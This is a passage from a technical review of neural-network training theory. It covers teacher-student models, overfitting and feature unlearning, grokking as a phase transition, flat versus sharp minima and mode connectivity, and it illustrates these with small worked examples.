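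The outcome also depends on the training rule. In Saad and Solla's model, training can't reach the perfect solution if the learning rate is above a limit, roughly 1.8 for three units. Inoue, Park and Okada found in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* that the plateau disappears with natural gradient descent at a low learning rate. This method measures the size of a step by how much it changes the network's output rather than its weights.

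Goldt and colleagues gave the student more hidden units than the teacher and added noise to the labels. When they trained only the first layer of networks with an S-shaped *g*, the extra units had no teacher units to match and fitted the noise, so larger students did worse. When they trained both layers, larger students did better, apparently because several student units together approximated one teacher unit and their errors partly averaged out. In networks with ReLU or linear units, there were better solutions than the ones SGD found. SGD would have stayed at these solutions if it had started there, but it did not reach them from small random weights.

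### Learning early and overfitting late

A student that never sees an example twice cannot memorize its training set. Most real training reuses data, and the network may then fit the noise in the labels. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, calculated how this happens in a network with *m* hidden units,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$$

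where the first-layer weight vectors *wᵢ* have length 1. The inputs are random vectors with *d* entries, and each label is a function of the input's component along one hidden direction, plus noise. Learning the feature means finding this direction. The network follows gradient flow on a fixed set of *n* examples. In the main illustrations *n*/(*md*) is 0.3, so there are more than three weights per example, and the network can fit the noise exactly.

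Montanari and Urbani used dynamical mean-field equations like those used for spherical spin glasses. To make the equations manageable, they replaced the network's error on each example with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and correlations. During one stage of training on pure noise, each hidden unit behaves like a mixed spherical spin glass. SGD runs on actual two-layer networks closely followed the calculated curves.

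If all the output weights *aᵢ* start at a fixed value that does not depend on *m*, the network goes through three stages:

- Up to times of order 1, the network learns the hidden direction. Training and test errors fall together.
- Between times of order 1 and order *m*, the training error falls slowly and the test error stays roughly constant, while the output weights gradually grow.
- From times of order *m*, the output weights reach a size of order √*m*, which is what fitting noise requires. The training error goes to zero, but the test error rises, and the first-layer weights lose most of their alignment with the hidden direction. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning.

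With *n*/(*md*) held fixed, larger networks therefore start to overfit later, even though they have more freedom to fit noise. Each output weight has to grow further before the network can fit the noise.

If the output weights start at a size of order √*m*, the network mostly skips the first stage. It quickly learns the best linear approximation to the target, and its first-layer weights then move in directions unrelated to the hidden one. The training error falls, but the test error does not improve. Researchers call training "lazy" when a network fits its data with little change in its features. Huang and Deng note that whether there is a sharp transition between lazy training and feature learning depends on the model.

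One of Montanari and Urbani's examples shows how much this matters. The target has a linear part with variance 0.9 and a cubic part with variance of about 0.17, and the noise has variance 0.09. They define the error as half the mean squared difference, so always answering zero gives an error of 0.578. With small initial output weights, the test error falls to about 0.045, which is the noise alone. With large ones, their formula gives

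$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.09 + 0.167\,(1+\gamma_0^2)\right]$$

where γ₀ is the initial size of the output weights divided by √*m*. This is at least 0.128, because the network never learns the cubic part. If training continues until the network fits the noise, the small start ends with a test error of about 0.13 to 0.15 too.

The data and the network are the same in all these cases, yet the starting scale and the stopping time change the test error about threefold. The best network here still has a training loss of about 0.045, so it does not count as a solution if solutions must have almost no training loss, and even a complete count of zero-loss solutions would leave it out. *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning* (2024) solves another model from any starting point and finds that the width and the learning rate of each layer also affect whether features change.

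Montanari and Urbani proved only part of this. One theorem bounds the gap between test and training error by a constant times (*a*₀ + *a*₁*t*)²/√*m*, where *a*₀ bounds the initial output weights and *a*₁ is a constant. Overfitting therefore cannot begin before times of order *m*^(1/4), which is much earlier than the predicted time of order *m*. Another theorem confirms the equations for the first stage. The account of unlearning relies on the Gaussian approximation and numerical solutions.

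### Good solutions that training does not reach

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, instead calculated what an ideal learner could know from the data. In their model, the number of hidden units is proportional to the number of inputs *d*, and the number of examples is proportional to *d*², so there are about as many examples as weights. A teacher network with the same architecture and random weights provides noisy labels. The ideal learner knows everything about how the teacher was made except its weights. It considers each possible set of weights in proportion to its posterior probability, the probability that it is the teacher's given the data.

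The calculation combines the replica method with tools for large random matrices. It splits the hidden units' response function into a linear component, a quadratic component and higher ones, with strengths μ₁, μ₂ and so on. For one hidden layer, two networks drawn from the posterior give outputs with a covariance of

$$K = \mu_1^2 + \frac{\mu_2^2}{2}R_2 + \mathbb{E}_v\left[v^2 g(Q(v))\right], \qquad g(x)=\sum_{\ell\ge 3}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}x^\ell$$

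and the ideal learner's error is the variance of the teacher's output minus *K*. *R*₂ measures how well the learner knows the quadratic part of the target. *Q*(*v*) is the overlap between student and teacher units whose output weight is *v*. With this much data, a student can learn the linear part completely and some of the quadratic part without any of its units resembling a teacher unit. The rest requires specialization, because *g* is zero when *Q* is zero.

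The equations for *R*₂ and *Q* can have several solutions. In the universal solution, *Q* is zero and the student is in effect a quadratic approximation of the teacher. In the specialized solution, the student's units match the teacher's. The universal solution has the higher posterior probability below a critical amount of data, and the specialized solution has the higher probability above it. Units with the largest output weights specialize first. In networks with two hidden layers, specialization spreads from the first hidden layer to the second.

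Barbier and colleagues then tested Adam and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for drawing samples from the posterior, above the critical amount. When the teacher's output weights were all equal or took only a few values, both algorithms quickly reached an error predicted by the universal solution and got stuck. The time to escape grew exponentially with *d*. Monte Carlo runs that started at the teacher stayed in the specialized state and had the error predicted for it, so that state exists but is hard to find. With output weights drawn from a bell curve, the tests were inconclusive about whether specialization is hard.

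The theory also accurately predicts the error of the stuck networks. The average prediction of many networks drawn from the universal state has an error ε, while a single network has an error of 2ε because its deviations don't cancel. Averaging *s* networks gives an error of (*s* + 1)ε/*s*. With ReLUs, Adam's error plateaued at 2ε when the student had the same width as the teacher. When the student had 500 hidden units and the teacher had 100, it plateaued at 1.2ε, the value for an average of five networks. Extra width seems to work like averaging here, but it did not help Adam specialize in a reasonable time.

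Above the critical amount of data, nearly all the posterior probability belongs to specialized networks. A network drawn from the posterior would therefore generalize better than one found by a feasible training run, the reverse of what happens in the binary perceptron.

The universal solution is the one the equations lead to when all the overlaps start at zero. It is a natural guess for the solution that training finds from a random start, and the experiments support this. But Barbier and colleagues make no theoretical claim about what happens during training, so the guess still needs checking in each new setting.

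### Grokking as a phase transition

In grokking, a network's accuracy on new inputs stays poor long after it has fitted its training data, then rises suddenly. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, compare this to vapor condensing into water. They trained networks with added noise and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) until they reached equilibrium. The noise makes the final weights follow a Gibbs distribution.

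In their first model, the teacher's output is a linear function plus a smaller cubic one. The probability that a student unit has overlap Φ with the teacher is proportional to

$$e^{-d\,S(\Phi)}$$

where *d* is the number of inputs. Because of the factor *d*, small differences in *S* have large effects: with 150 inputs, a point where *S* is lower by 0.1 is about three million times more likely. At first, the lowest point of *S* is at Φ = 0, where units ignore the teacher's nonlinear part. As the data increase or the noise falls, new minima near Φ = ±1 become equally deep, and some units jump to them. A transition in which the system jumps between separate minima like this is called first-order.

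The units do not all jump into alignment with the teacher at once, because each one that aligns reduces the remaining error, which weakens the pull on the others. For a while, aligned and unaligned units coexist, as droplets do with vapor.

The theory puts the start of this mixed phase where a certain combination of settings reaches about 30.2:

$$u = \frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 dN}$$

Here *n* is the number of examples, *N* the number of hidden units, σ² the noise strength, and σ*ₐ*² sets the scale of the output weights. With 3,000 examples, 150 inputs, 700 hidden units and σ*ₐ*² = 8/700, the formula gives a noise strength of 0.18. In experiments, the networks began to learn the cubic part near that value, and the change became sharper as Rubin and colleagues scaled the system up. They estimate that a method with fixed features would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part.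 Their second model, which learns addition modulo a prime number, has similar phases.

The calculation predicts well whether a fully equilibrated network has learned the feature, but not when grokking happens during a run, because it does not include training time. It also replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all inputs, which removes the gap between training and test performance that defines grokking. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes the two minima as changing places as training time increases, but Rubin and colleagues varied the noise, the amount of data and the width, not training time.

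Researchers also disagree about the type of transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) cites some who interpret grokking as slow relaxation, as in a glass, with no phase transition. It notes that a delayed, sudden improvement does not by itself show which account is right, and proposes comparing systems of different sizes to rule out a smooth change before asking what kind of transition it is.

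### What has to be known in advance

All of these calculations start with a formula for the distribution of inputs and a known rule for the labels, called the teacher. Those that follow training also need the starting weights and the training rule. The teacher is especially important because the overlap between student and teacher is undefined without it. *A primer on analytical learning dynamics of nonlinear neural networks* describes characterizing training in general as an open problem, and presents the teacher-student setting as a restriction that makes it tractable.

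Recent work relaxes these conditions one or two at a time. Barbier and colleagues replaced random inputs with MNIST images shrunk to 12 × 12 pixels. Their theory still described the error well except when there were few examples, but a random teacher network still provided the labels. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, calculated training on inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others, using two-layer networks with linear units, which can only learn linear functions. *Singular Perturbations and Hierarchical Learning in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) drops the assumption that the student's form matches the target's. It proves when the network learns the constant and linear parts of the target, but only for an infinitely wide network trained on the whole distribution of inputs instead of a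 finite sample.

Large language models are much further from meeting these conditions. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of human text, and no known teacher network produced it, so researchers have no list of hidden features whose overlaps with the model's weights they could track. Developers know the distribution of the starting weights for the first stage of training because they choose it. Later stages start from weights that earlier training produced, and nobody has a comparable description of those.

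## Flat and sharp minima in trained networks

Researchers can measure how steeply the loss rises around a solution even in large networks trained on real data. Unlike the theories of two-layer networks, this measurement doesn't require a formula for the inputs or a teacher for the labels. Since the 1990s, many researchers have thought that this steepness explains why training finds solutions that do well on new inputs.

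Researchers usually measure the flatness of a minimum by its sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at that point. If the sharpness is λ, moving the weights a small distance ε in the direction of greatest curvature raises the loss by about ½λε². Some researchers instead use the trace of the Hessian, the sum of all its eigenvalues.

The flat-minima hypothesis makes two claims: training prefers flat minima to sharp ones, and flat minima generalize better. Either could be true without the other. A loss with only two weights is enough to illustrate most of the arguments:

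$$L(w_1,w_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1w_2-1)^2$$

The network here multiplies its input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂, and its only training example has an input of 1 and a label of 1. Any two weights whose product is 1 form a solution, and all these solutions compute the same function. The Hessian at a solution has eigenvalues 0 and *w*₁² + *w*₂², so the sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

### From flat regions to Entropy-SGD

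In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. They argued that the weights there need less precision, so the network takes fewer digits to write down. This makes the network simpler, and simpler models tend to overfit less.

The idea became popular after *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) compared networks trained with different batch sizes, meaning different numbers of examples used to estimate each gradient. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks on images or speech, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. The two versions of each network fitted the training data about equally well, but the small-batch version was more accurate on test data, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. To measure sharpness, they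 searched a small box around each solution for the largest increase in loss. This increase was roughly 9 to 220 times as large for the large-batch solutions. They proposed that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp basins, while the weights can stay in flat ones.

The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Batch size changed both sharpness and accuracy, so neither necessarily caused the other. Across networks, a larger difference in sharpness also did not always come with a larger difference in accuracy. On MNIST, the large-batch solutions were 167 times as sharp but only 0.2 points less accurate, although a network that is already right 98% of the time has little room to improve. For one of the networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small color photographs in 100 classes, they were nine times as sharp and 3.1 points less accurate.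 *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) points out that small-batch runs also ended farther from their starting weights, a difference that Keskar and colleagues mentioned only briefly.

Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, brought local entropy from the binary perceptron to deep networks. Continuous weights leave nothing to count, so they replaced the number of nearby solutions with an integral:

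$$F(w,\gamma) = \log\int \exp\Big(-L(w') - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w'\|^2\Big)\,dw'$$

A large γ restricts the integral to settings near *w*. *F* is high where many nearby settings have a low loss, even if the loss at *w* is not the lowest. The gradient of *F* points from *w* to the average position ⟨*w′*⟩ under the weighting in the integral. The algorithm estimates this average with a short noisy run around *w*, moves *w* towards it, and repeats. If a wide valley and a narrow valley of equal depth are both nearby, the average is closer to the wide one. In the two-weight example with γ = 100, *F* is about 0.34 higher at (1, 1) than at (10, 0.1).

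Entropy-SGD had test errors comparable to those of competitive methods on images and text, and it trained recurrent networks about twice as fast. This only weakly supports the second claim, because deliberately searching for wide valleys improved accuracy very little.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced SAM, which has had more success. SAM lowers the highest loss it can find within a small distance of the current weights. Within a distance of 0.1, the highest loss is about 0.01 at (1, 1) and 0.5 at (10, 0.1). *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) credits SAM and its variants with consistently improving generalization across many architectures and datasets. These improvements are probably the best practical evidence for the second claim, if SAM works by reducing sharpness.

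### The rescaling objection

In the two-weight example, flatness cannot explain generalization, because all the solutions generalize equally well. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the same problem arises in ReLU networks. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input. They proved that rescaling any minimum with a nonzero Hessian in this way can make it arbitrarily sharp.

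Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region instead of the curvature does not help. In the two-weight example, this region is a strip that narrows as *w*₁ grows but never ends, and its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved that the volume is also infinite for minima of one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, so all of these minima are infinitely flat by this definition.

The argument about precision fails in a similar way. If only one weight changes at a time and the product must stay within about 10% of 1, *w*₂ can be off by 0.1 at (1, 1) but only by 0.01 at (10, 0.1). At the second point, *w*₁ can be off by 1. Each of these errors is 10% of the weight, so both solutions need the same number of significant digits.

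Huang and Deng write that local entropy resolves this ambiguity. It does for the binary perceptron, whose weights cannot be rescaled, but not in general for continuous weights with ordinary distance. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function but have different local entropies.

Rescaling can raise sharpness without limit, but it can lower it only to a minimum, which the example reaches at (1, 1). *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) extends this to deeper linear networks, where the lowest possible sharpness grows in proportion to the depth. If a product of *L* weights must equal 1, the lowest sharpness is *L*. The objection is also about which minima exist, and training might never reach the badly rescaled ones.

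### Which minima are stable

Near a minimum, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the deviation along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. The deviation shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so a run can settle at a minimum only if the sharpness, the largest curvature there, is below 2/η. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20. At (1, 1) the sharpness is 2 and the factor is 0.8, so a run can settle there. At (10, 0.1) the sharpness is about 100 and the factor is about −9, so a deviation along the sharpest direction switches sign and grows about ninefold with every step.

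In the example, we can follow what happens to a run that starts near an unstable minimum. Gradient flow keeps *w*₁² − *w*₂² constant, so it has no preference for flat solutions. If it starts near a sharp one, it ends there. A step of size η instead multiplies this difference by

$$1 - \eta^2(w_1w_2-1)^2$$

A run that overshoots moderately therefore brings the two weights closer in size, and solutions with more equal weights are flatter. A run that starts at (5, 0.21), next to a minimum with a sharpness of 25, oscillates more and more widely. Its loss rises from about 0.001 to 8.4 in 12 steps, then falls, and the run settles near (3.57, 0.28), where the sharpness is 12.8. Researchers call this a catapult. A run that starts at (10, 0.11) oscillates too widely and diverges.

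Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, extended the stability argument to SGD. They found that stability also depends on non-uniformity, or how much the curvature varies between training examples. With batches of one example, the average squared deviation changes at each step by a factor of

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^2 + \eta^2 s^2$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the curvature across examples. Larger batches shrink the second term and leave the first unchanged, whereas the step size affects both.

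Suppose the two-weight network has two training examples whose squared inputs are 0.2 and 1.8, with labels equal to the inputs. The average loss is the same as before, but at a solution with sharpness λ the two examples have curvatures of 0.2λ and 1.8λ. With a step size of 0.1, the limit on sharpness falls from 20 for full-batch descent to 12.2 for single-example SGD. This lower limit is consistent with Keskar and colleagues' finding that small batches lead to flatter solutions, and it does not require noise to carry a run over a barrier.

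Stability rules out some minima but does not rank the rest. In the original example, full-batch gradient descent can settle at any solution where *w*₁ is between about 0.22 and 4.47, depending on where it starts.

### The edge of stability

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that sharpness usually rises during full-batch gradient descent, whereas it should fall if training simply preferred flat minima. This rise, called progressive sharpening, stops when sharpness reaches about 2/η, where η is the step size. The run then stays near this threshold, called the edge of stability. Very small steps can keep a run from reaching it, but the paper treats reaching it as typical for standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

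*Self-Stabilization* (2022) explains that third-order terms in the loss let a run stay at the edge without diverging. When sharpness passes 2/η, the weights start to oscillate along the sharpest direction. The oscillation pushes them towards regions with lower sharpness, as in the catapult. It then dies down, and sharpening resumes.

This analysis assumes progressive sharpening without explaining it. One cause is that fitting the data requires a minimum amount of curvature. In the two-weight example, a run that starts at (0.1, 0.1) has an initial sharpness of 0.99 and must end with at least 2. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) found that progressive sharpening occurs only when sharpness would stabilize above its initial level and the effective learning rate is small enough for it to rise. A run that starts at a very sharp point can become flatter instead.

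The type of loss also affects curvature. Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, studied classifiers trained with cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability the network gives to the correct class. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew and then declined during training. Part of the decline follows from the formula for the loss. The curvature contains factors *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is a predicted probability, and these fall from 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 to about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99, so the loss can become flatter just because the network becomes more confident. Fort and Ganguli also explain the large outlying eigenvalues, which the semicircle of a spherical spin glass lacks. There is one for each class, and they arise because the gradients of a given output are similar across many examples.

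The edge of stability resembles the marginal minima of spin glasses in that an eigenvalue of the Hessian is at its limit. At the edge of stability this is the largest eigenvalue, not the smallest as in spin glasses, and the limit is set by the step size rather than the landscape. For full-batch descent, the step size often predicts the final sharpness very well, which a count of minima that ignores step size could not do.

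### When the noise favors sharp solutions

Huang and Deng argue that the edge of stability supports the preference for flat minima, because SGD usually settles at a lower sharpness than full-batch descent with the same step size. SGD's noise is also strongest along the sharpest directions, which helps drive it out of sharp minima. But they note that the preference for flat minima can reverse.

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, solved a case where this happens. Earlier work had found that SGD with small steps approximately minimizes

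$$L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}_B\|g_B(w)\|^2$$

where *g_B* is the gradient on a random batch *B*. If the labels are noisy, the gradients of individual batches are not zero even at the best possible fit, so SGD drifts along the set of solutions towards those with the smallest gradient fluctuations. These are not always the flattest solutions. Sharpness (the trace, in this model) depends on how sensitive all the outputs are to the weights, while the fluctuations depend mostly on how sensitive the noisiest outputs are.

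Xu and colleagues proved that in deep linear networks, minimizing the fluctuations leads to the same sharpness from any starting point. This sharpness is the lowest possible if the label noise is independent and equally strong in all outputs, but it can be arbitrarily high if the noise is uneven.

Two copies of the two-weight network side by side show how this happens. Each output should reproduce its own input, and the inputs are independent with variance 1. In the flattest solution, the four weights within the copies are all 1, and the trace is 8. If the label noise is ten times as strong in the second output as in the first, Xu and colleagues' formula gives a trace of 18.7 at SGD's solution, although the network still computes the same function. In the first copy, the first-layer weight shrinks to about 0.375 and the second-layer weight grows to 2.67. The first copy's hidden unit is also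 connected to the noisy second output, with a weight of zero. The noise makes this weight fluctuate in proportion to the hidden unit's activity, so SGD reduces the fluctuations by keeping that activity low.

In experiments, multilayer networks, recurrent networks and transformers (the architecture behind large language models) also became sharper as the label noise became more uneven. When Xu and colleagues switched a linear network from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the sharpening stopped. They suggest that language models may show this effect because a word like "the" is much easier to predict than most nouns, which makes the noise very uneven. Their theory covers only small step sizes, which keep training far from the stability limit. With larger steps, that limit should cap how sharp the solutions become.

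### Flatness and accuracy

The second claim needs a measure that rescaling cannot change, such as adaptive sharpness, which allows each weight to change only in proportion to its size. Adaptive sharpness is the same at every solution of the two-weight example. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested whether it predicts test error in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. They ranked a set of networks by adaptive sharpness and by test error, then measured how well the two rankings agree, on a scale from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order.

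Among 56 image-recognition transformers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation between test error and sharpness was close to zero or negative, depending on whether the networks' outputs were normalized. Among 72 versions of CLIP, a model of images and text, nearly all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet, flatter versions did consistently worse on out-of-distribution images such as sketches. The learning rate probably explains much of this pattern. A large learning rate tends to lead to flatter solutions, but it also overwrites more of the general features that CLIP had learned from a much larger dataset.

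Across 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, the correlation between sharpness and error was never above 0.04. This was true even on a set of out-of-distribution sentences where the copies' error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

Perhaps these networks were too large or too far from an exact fit. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 ResNets (a type of convolutional network) and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%. Sharpness did predict test error among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation (random alteration of the training images). But across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, again depending on normalization, and for the transformers it was as low as −0.68. These results are strong evidence against flatness as a general predictor of accuracy, but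 flatness may still help when all other settings are equal.

A simple model explains why no single measure works everywhere: a linear function whose coefficients β are each the product of two weights, as in the two-weight example. With suitable scaling, its average-case adaptive sharpness is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and its worst-case adaptive sharpness is the largest of those values. For the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0), both measures equal 1. For (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the average-case measure is 2 and the worst-case measure is 0.5. The first function is therefore flatter by the average-case measure, and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure. Which one generalizes better depends on whether few or many inputs matter in the true rule, which neither measure takes into account.

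Researchers continue to propose sharpness measures that rescaling does not affect. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) introduces one based on an entropy of the Hessian's eigenvalues and reports a strong correlation with generalization, but notes that measures with the same invariance can differ in how well they track generalization. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) uses several such measures and interprets one, relative flatness, as describing the learned solution. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness* defines the size of a weight change by how much it alters the network's predictions, and derives a bound on test error from the resulting flatness. For CLIP, *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) found that sharpness measured layer by layer predicted the accuracy of networks whose weights lie between the original and fine-tuned ones, while overall sharpness did not.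 With so many proposed measures, a good correlation in one set of networks is only modest evidence for a measure until it also succeeds in others.

### The flattest solutions can memorize

A narrower version of the second claim is that the flattest solutions always generalize, though sharp ones may too. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, tested this with two-layer ReLU networks. Each input was a list of *d* random signs, and the correct label was the product of the first two. Their experiments used *d* = 30 and 100 training examples.

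They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. When a network *f* fits all *n* examples exactly and the loss is the mean squared error, the trace is

$$\mathrm{Tr}(H) = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla_w f(x_i)\|^2$$

This is the average squared sensitivity of the network's outputs on the training inputs. If the hidden units have biases (adjustable constants added to their weighted sums), the trace is at least 4√(*d* + 1), or about 22.3 for 30 signs. Wen and colleagues found two networks that reach this minimum. One has four active hidden units, one for each combination of the first two signs, and gives the correct answer for every input. The other has a separate hidden unit for each training example, which responds only to that example, so the network outputs zero for the roughly one billion inputs outside the training set.

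Removing the biases changes the result. A ReLU without a bias is active for about half of all inputs, so it cannot respond to just one. Wen and colleagues proved that the flattest solutions of these networks generalize well once the number of examples grows somewhat faster than *d*. They also studied simplified versions of batch normalization and layer normalization, which rescale the hidden activity across a batch of examples or within a single example. Their batch normalization results hold only for a special type of training set. They then trained all four kinds of network with SAM.

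| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest solutions generalize? | Did SAM's solution generalize? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalization | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalization | No | Yes |

In the network with biases, SAM found a flatter solution than ordinary gradient descent with weight decay, but SAM's solution did much worse on new inputs. With layer normalization, SAM generalized almost perfectly even though equally flat memorizing solutions exist, so low sharpness cannot alone explain why it found the better one. Wen and colleagues do not know what else was responsible. SAM's practical success is therefore weaker evidence for the second claim than it seems.

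Flatness can still rule out some functions. If the label in the two-weight example were 15 instead of 1, even the flattest solution would have a sharpness of 30. Gradient descent with a step size η of 0.1 could not settle at any solution, because its limit is 2/η, or 20. In a larger network, the same limit excludes every function that the network can compute only at a higher sharpness. Among the remaining functions, the sharpness of an exact fit depends on how sensitive the network's outputs on the training inputs are to its weights. Sharpness therefore constrains the outputs on other inputs only as far as the architecture ties them to the training inputs.

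## Low-loss paths between trained networks

Sharpness describes the loss around a single solution. Researchers can also examine the loss between two solutions from separate training runs. The two networks are mode connected if the loss stays low along the whole of some path between them ("mode" here means a minimum).

The simplest path is a straight line, along which every weight moves at a constant rate from its value in network A to its value in network B. The loss barrier is the highest loss on this line minus the average loss of the two ends:

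$$\text{barrier} = \max_{0\le\lambda\le 1} L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_A)+L(\theta_B)\big)$$

Even two networks that compute the same function can have a high barrier between them. Take a network with one input and two hidden ReLUs:

$$f(x) = a_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x) + a_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x)$$

The training examples are *x* = 1 and *x* = −1, both with the label 1, and the loss is half the squared error, averaged over the two. Network A has *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = −1, network B has *w*₁ = −1 and *w*₂ = 1, and each network has both output weights equal to 1. Both networks output |*x*|, so their loss is zero. Halfway between them, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input and the barrier is 0.5.

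Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of large image classifiers from different random starts. For one architecture, test error on CIFAR-10 reached 90% in the middle of the straight line between the two networks' weights, no better than random guessing among ten classes.

### Paths with a bend

Garipov and colleagues found that a single bend is usually enough to avoid the barrier. Their path runs straight from A to a third point θ and then straight on to B. They keep the ends fixed and train θ to lower the average loss along the path,

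$$\ell(\theta) = \int_0^1 L(\phi_\theta(t))\,dt$$

where φ(*t*) is the point a fraction *t* of the way through. Each training step picks a random point on the path and shifts the bend in the direction that lowers the loss there. For a deep ResNet on CIFAR-100, both the training loss and the test error stayed almost constant along the finished path.

*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) reached the same conclusion with a method that chemists use to study how molecules rearrange. The method places a chain of points between the two networks and lets each point move downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so that the points do not all slide into the nearest minimum. It then spaces the points evenly again and adds new ones wherever the loss between neighbors is too high. Along the paths for a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10,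 the training loss peaked at 0.032 on average, compared with 0.016 at the ends and 2.3 for an untrained network. The test error rose from 8.5% to 8.9%. The paths were less flat on CIFAR-100, where the training loss of a 56-layer ResNet rose from 0.043 to 0.298.

Spare units help explain why such paths exist. In the two-unit example, every path from A to B has to take *w*₁ through zero. At that moment the other unit must handle both examples alone, but it can respond to only one of them, so the loss reaches at least 0.25. A third hidden unit removes this barrier:

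1. Set the third unit's input weight to 1 while its output weight is still zero, then raise its output weight to 1 while lowering *a*₁ to zero.
2. Move *w*₁ from 1 to −1, which has no effect while *a*₁ is zero.
3. Raise *a*₁ to 1 while lowering *a*₂ to zero, and then move *w*₂ from −1 to 1.
4. Raise *a*₂ to 1 while lowering the third unit's output weight to zero.

The network outputs |*x*| throughout. Draxler and colleagues describe a similar exchange in a network that learns the exclusive-or function. In their experiments, the rise in loss tended to shrink as networks became wider and deeper.

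These findings are evidence against the idea that trained networks sit at the bottoms of separate valleys. If the low-loss region is connected, the number of separate minima is not very meaningful, although the region's volume still is. *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) extended the result from paths to multi-dimensional low-loss regions that join many independently trained networks.

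The function changes along these paths, unlike in the three-unit example, where the path joins different descriptions of one function. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of the network at one end of a path with those of a network further along it. When the second network was at least about 40% of the way along, this average was as accurate as the average for the two ends. Averaging helps only when networks make different mistakes, so the two networks must compute different functions.

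### How early a run commits to a region

Requiring low loss along a straight line is a stricter test than allowing a bent path, and it can show when training settles on a particular region. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network partway, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the images randomly ordered and altered in different ways. They measured the error along the line between the finished copies and counted a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier.

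When Frankle and colleagues made the copies before any training, only a small network for MNIST had no error barrier between them. For the larger networks, the error midway between the copies rose to the level of guessing. Training these networks briefly before copying them removed the barrier. This took 3% of the run for a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 20% for a 50-layer one on ImageNet, measured by test error. Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, so they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with a full-length run after each split, and the results barely changed.

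After this early period, the order of the data no longer affects which linearly connected region a run ends in, though it may still affect where in that region the run ends. The experiment does not show whether networks in different regions compute different functions. Early training might fix only the arrangement of the hidden units, as in Saad and Solla's two-layer networks.

### Networks with their hidden units in a different order

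Networks A and B in the two-unit example differ only in the order of their hidden units. Swapping B's units, along with their input and output weights, turns B into A and removes the barrier. Under this permutation symmetry, a layer with *m* units has *m*! orderings that compute the same function, and a network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ such orderings.

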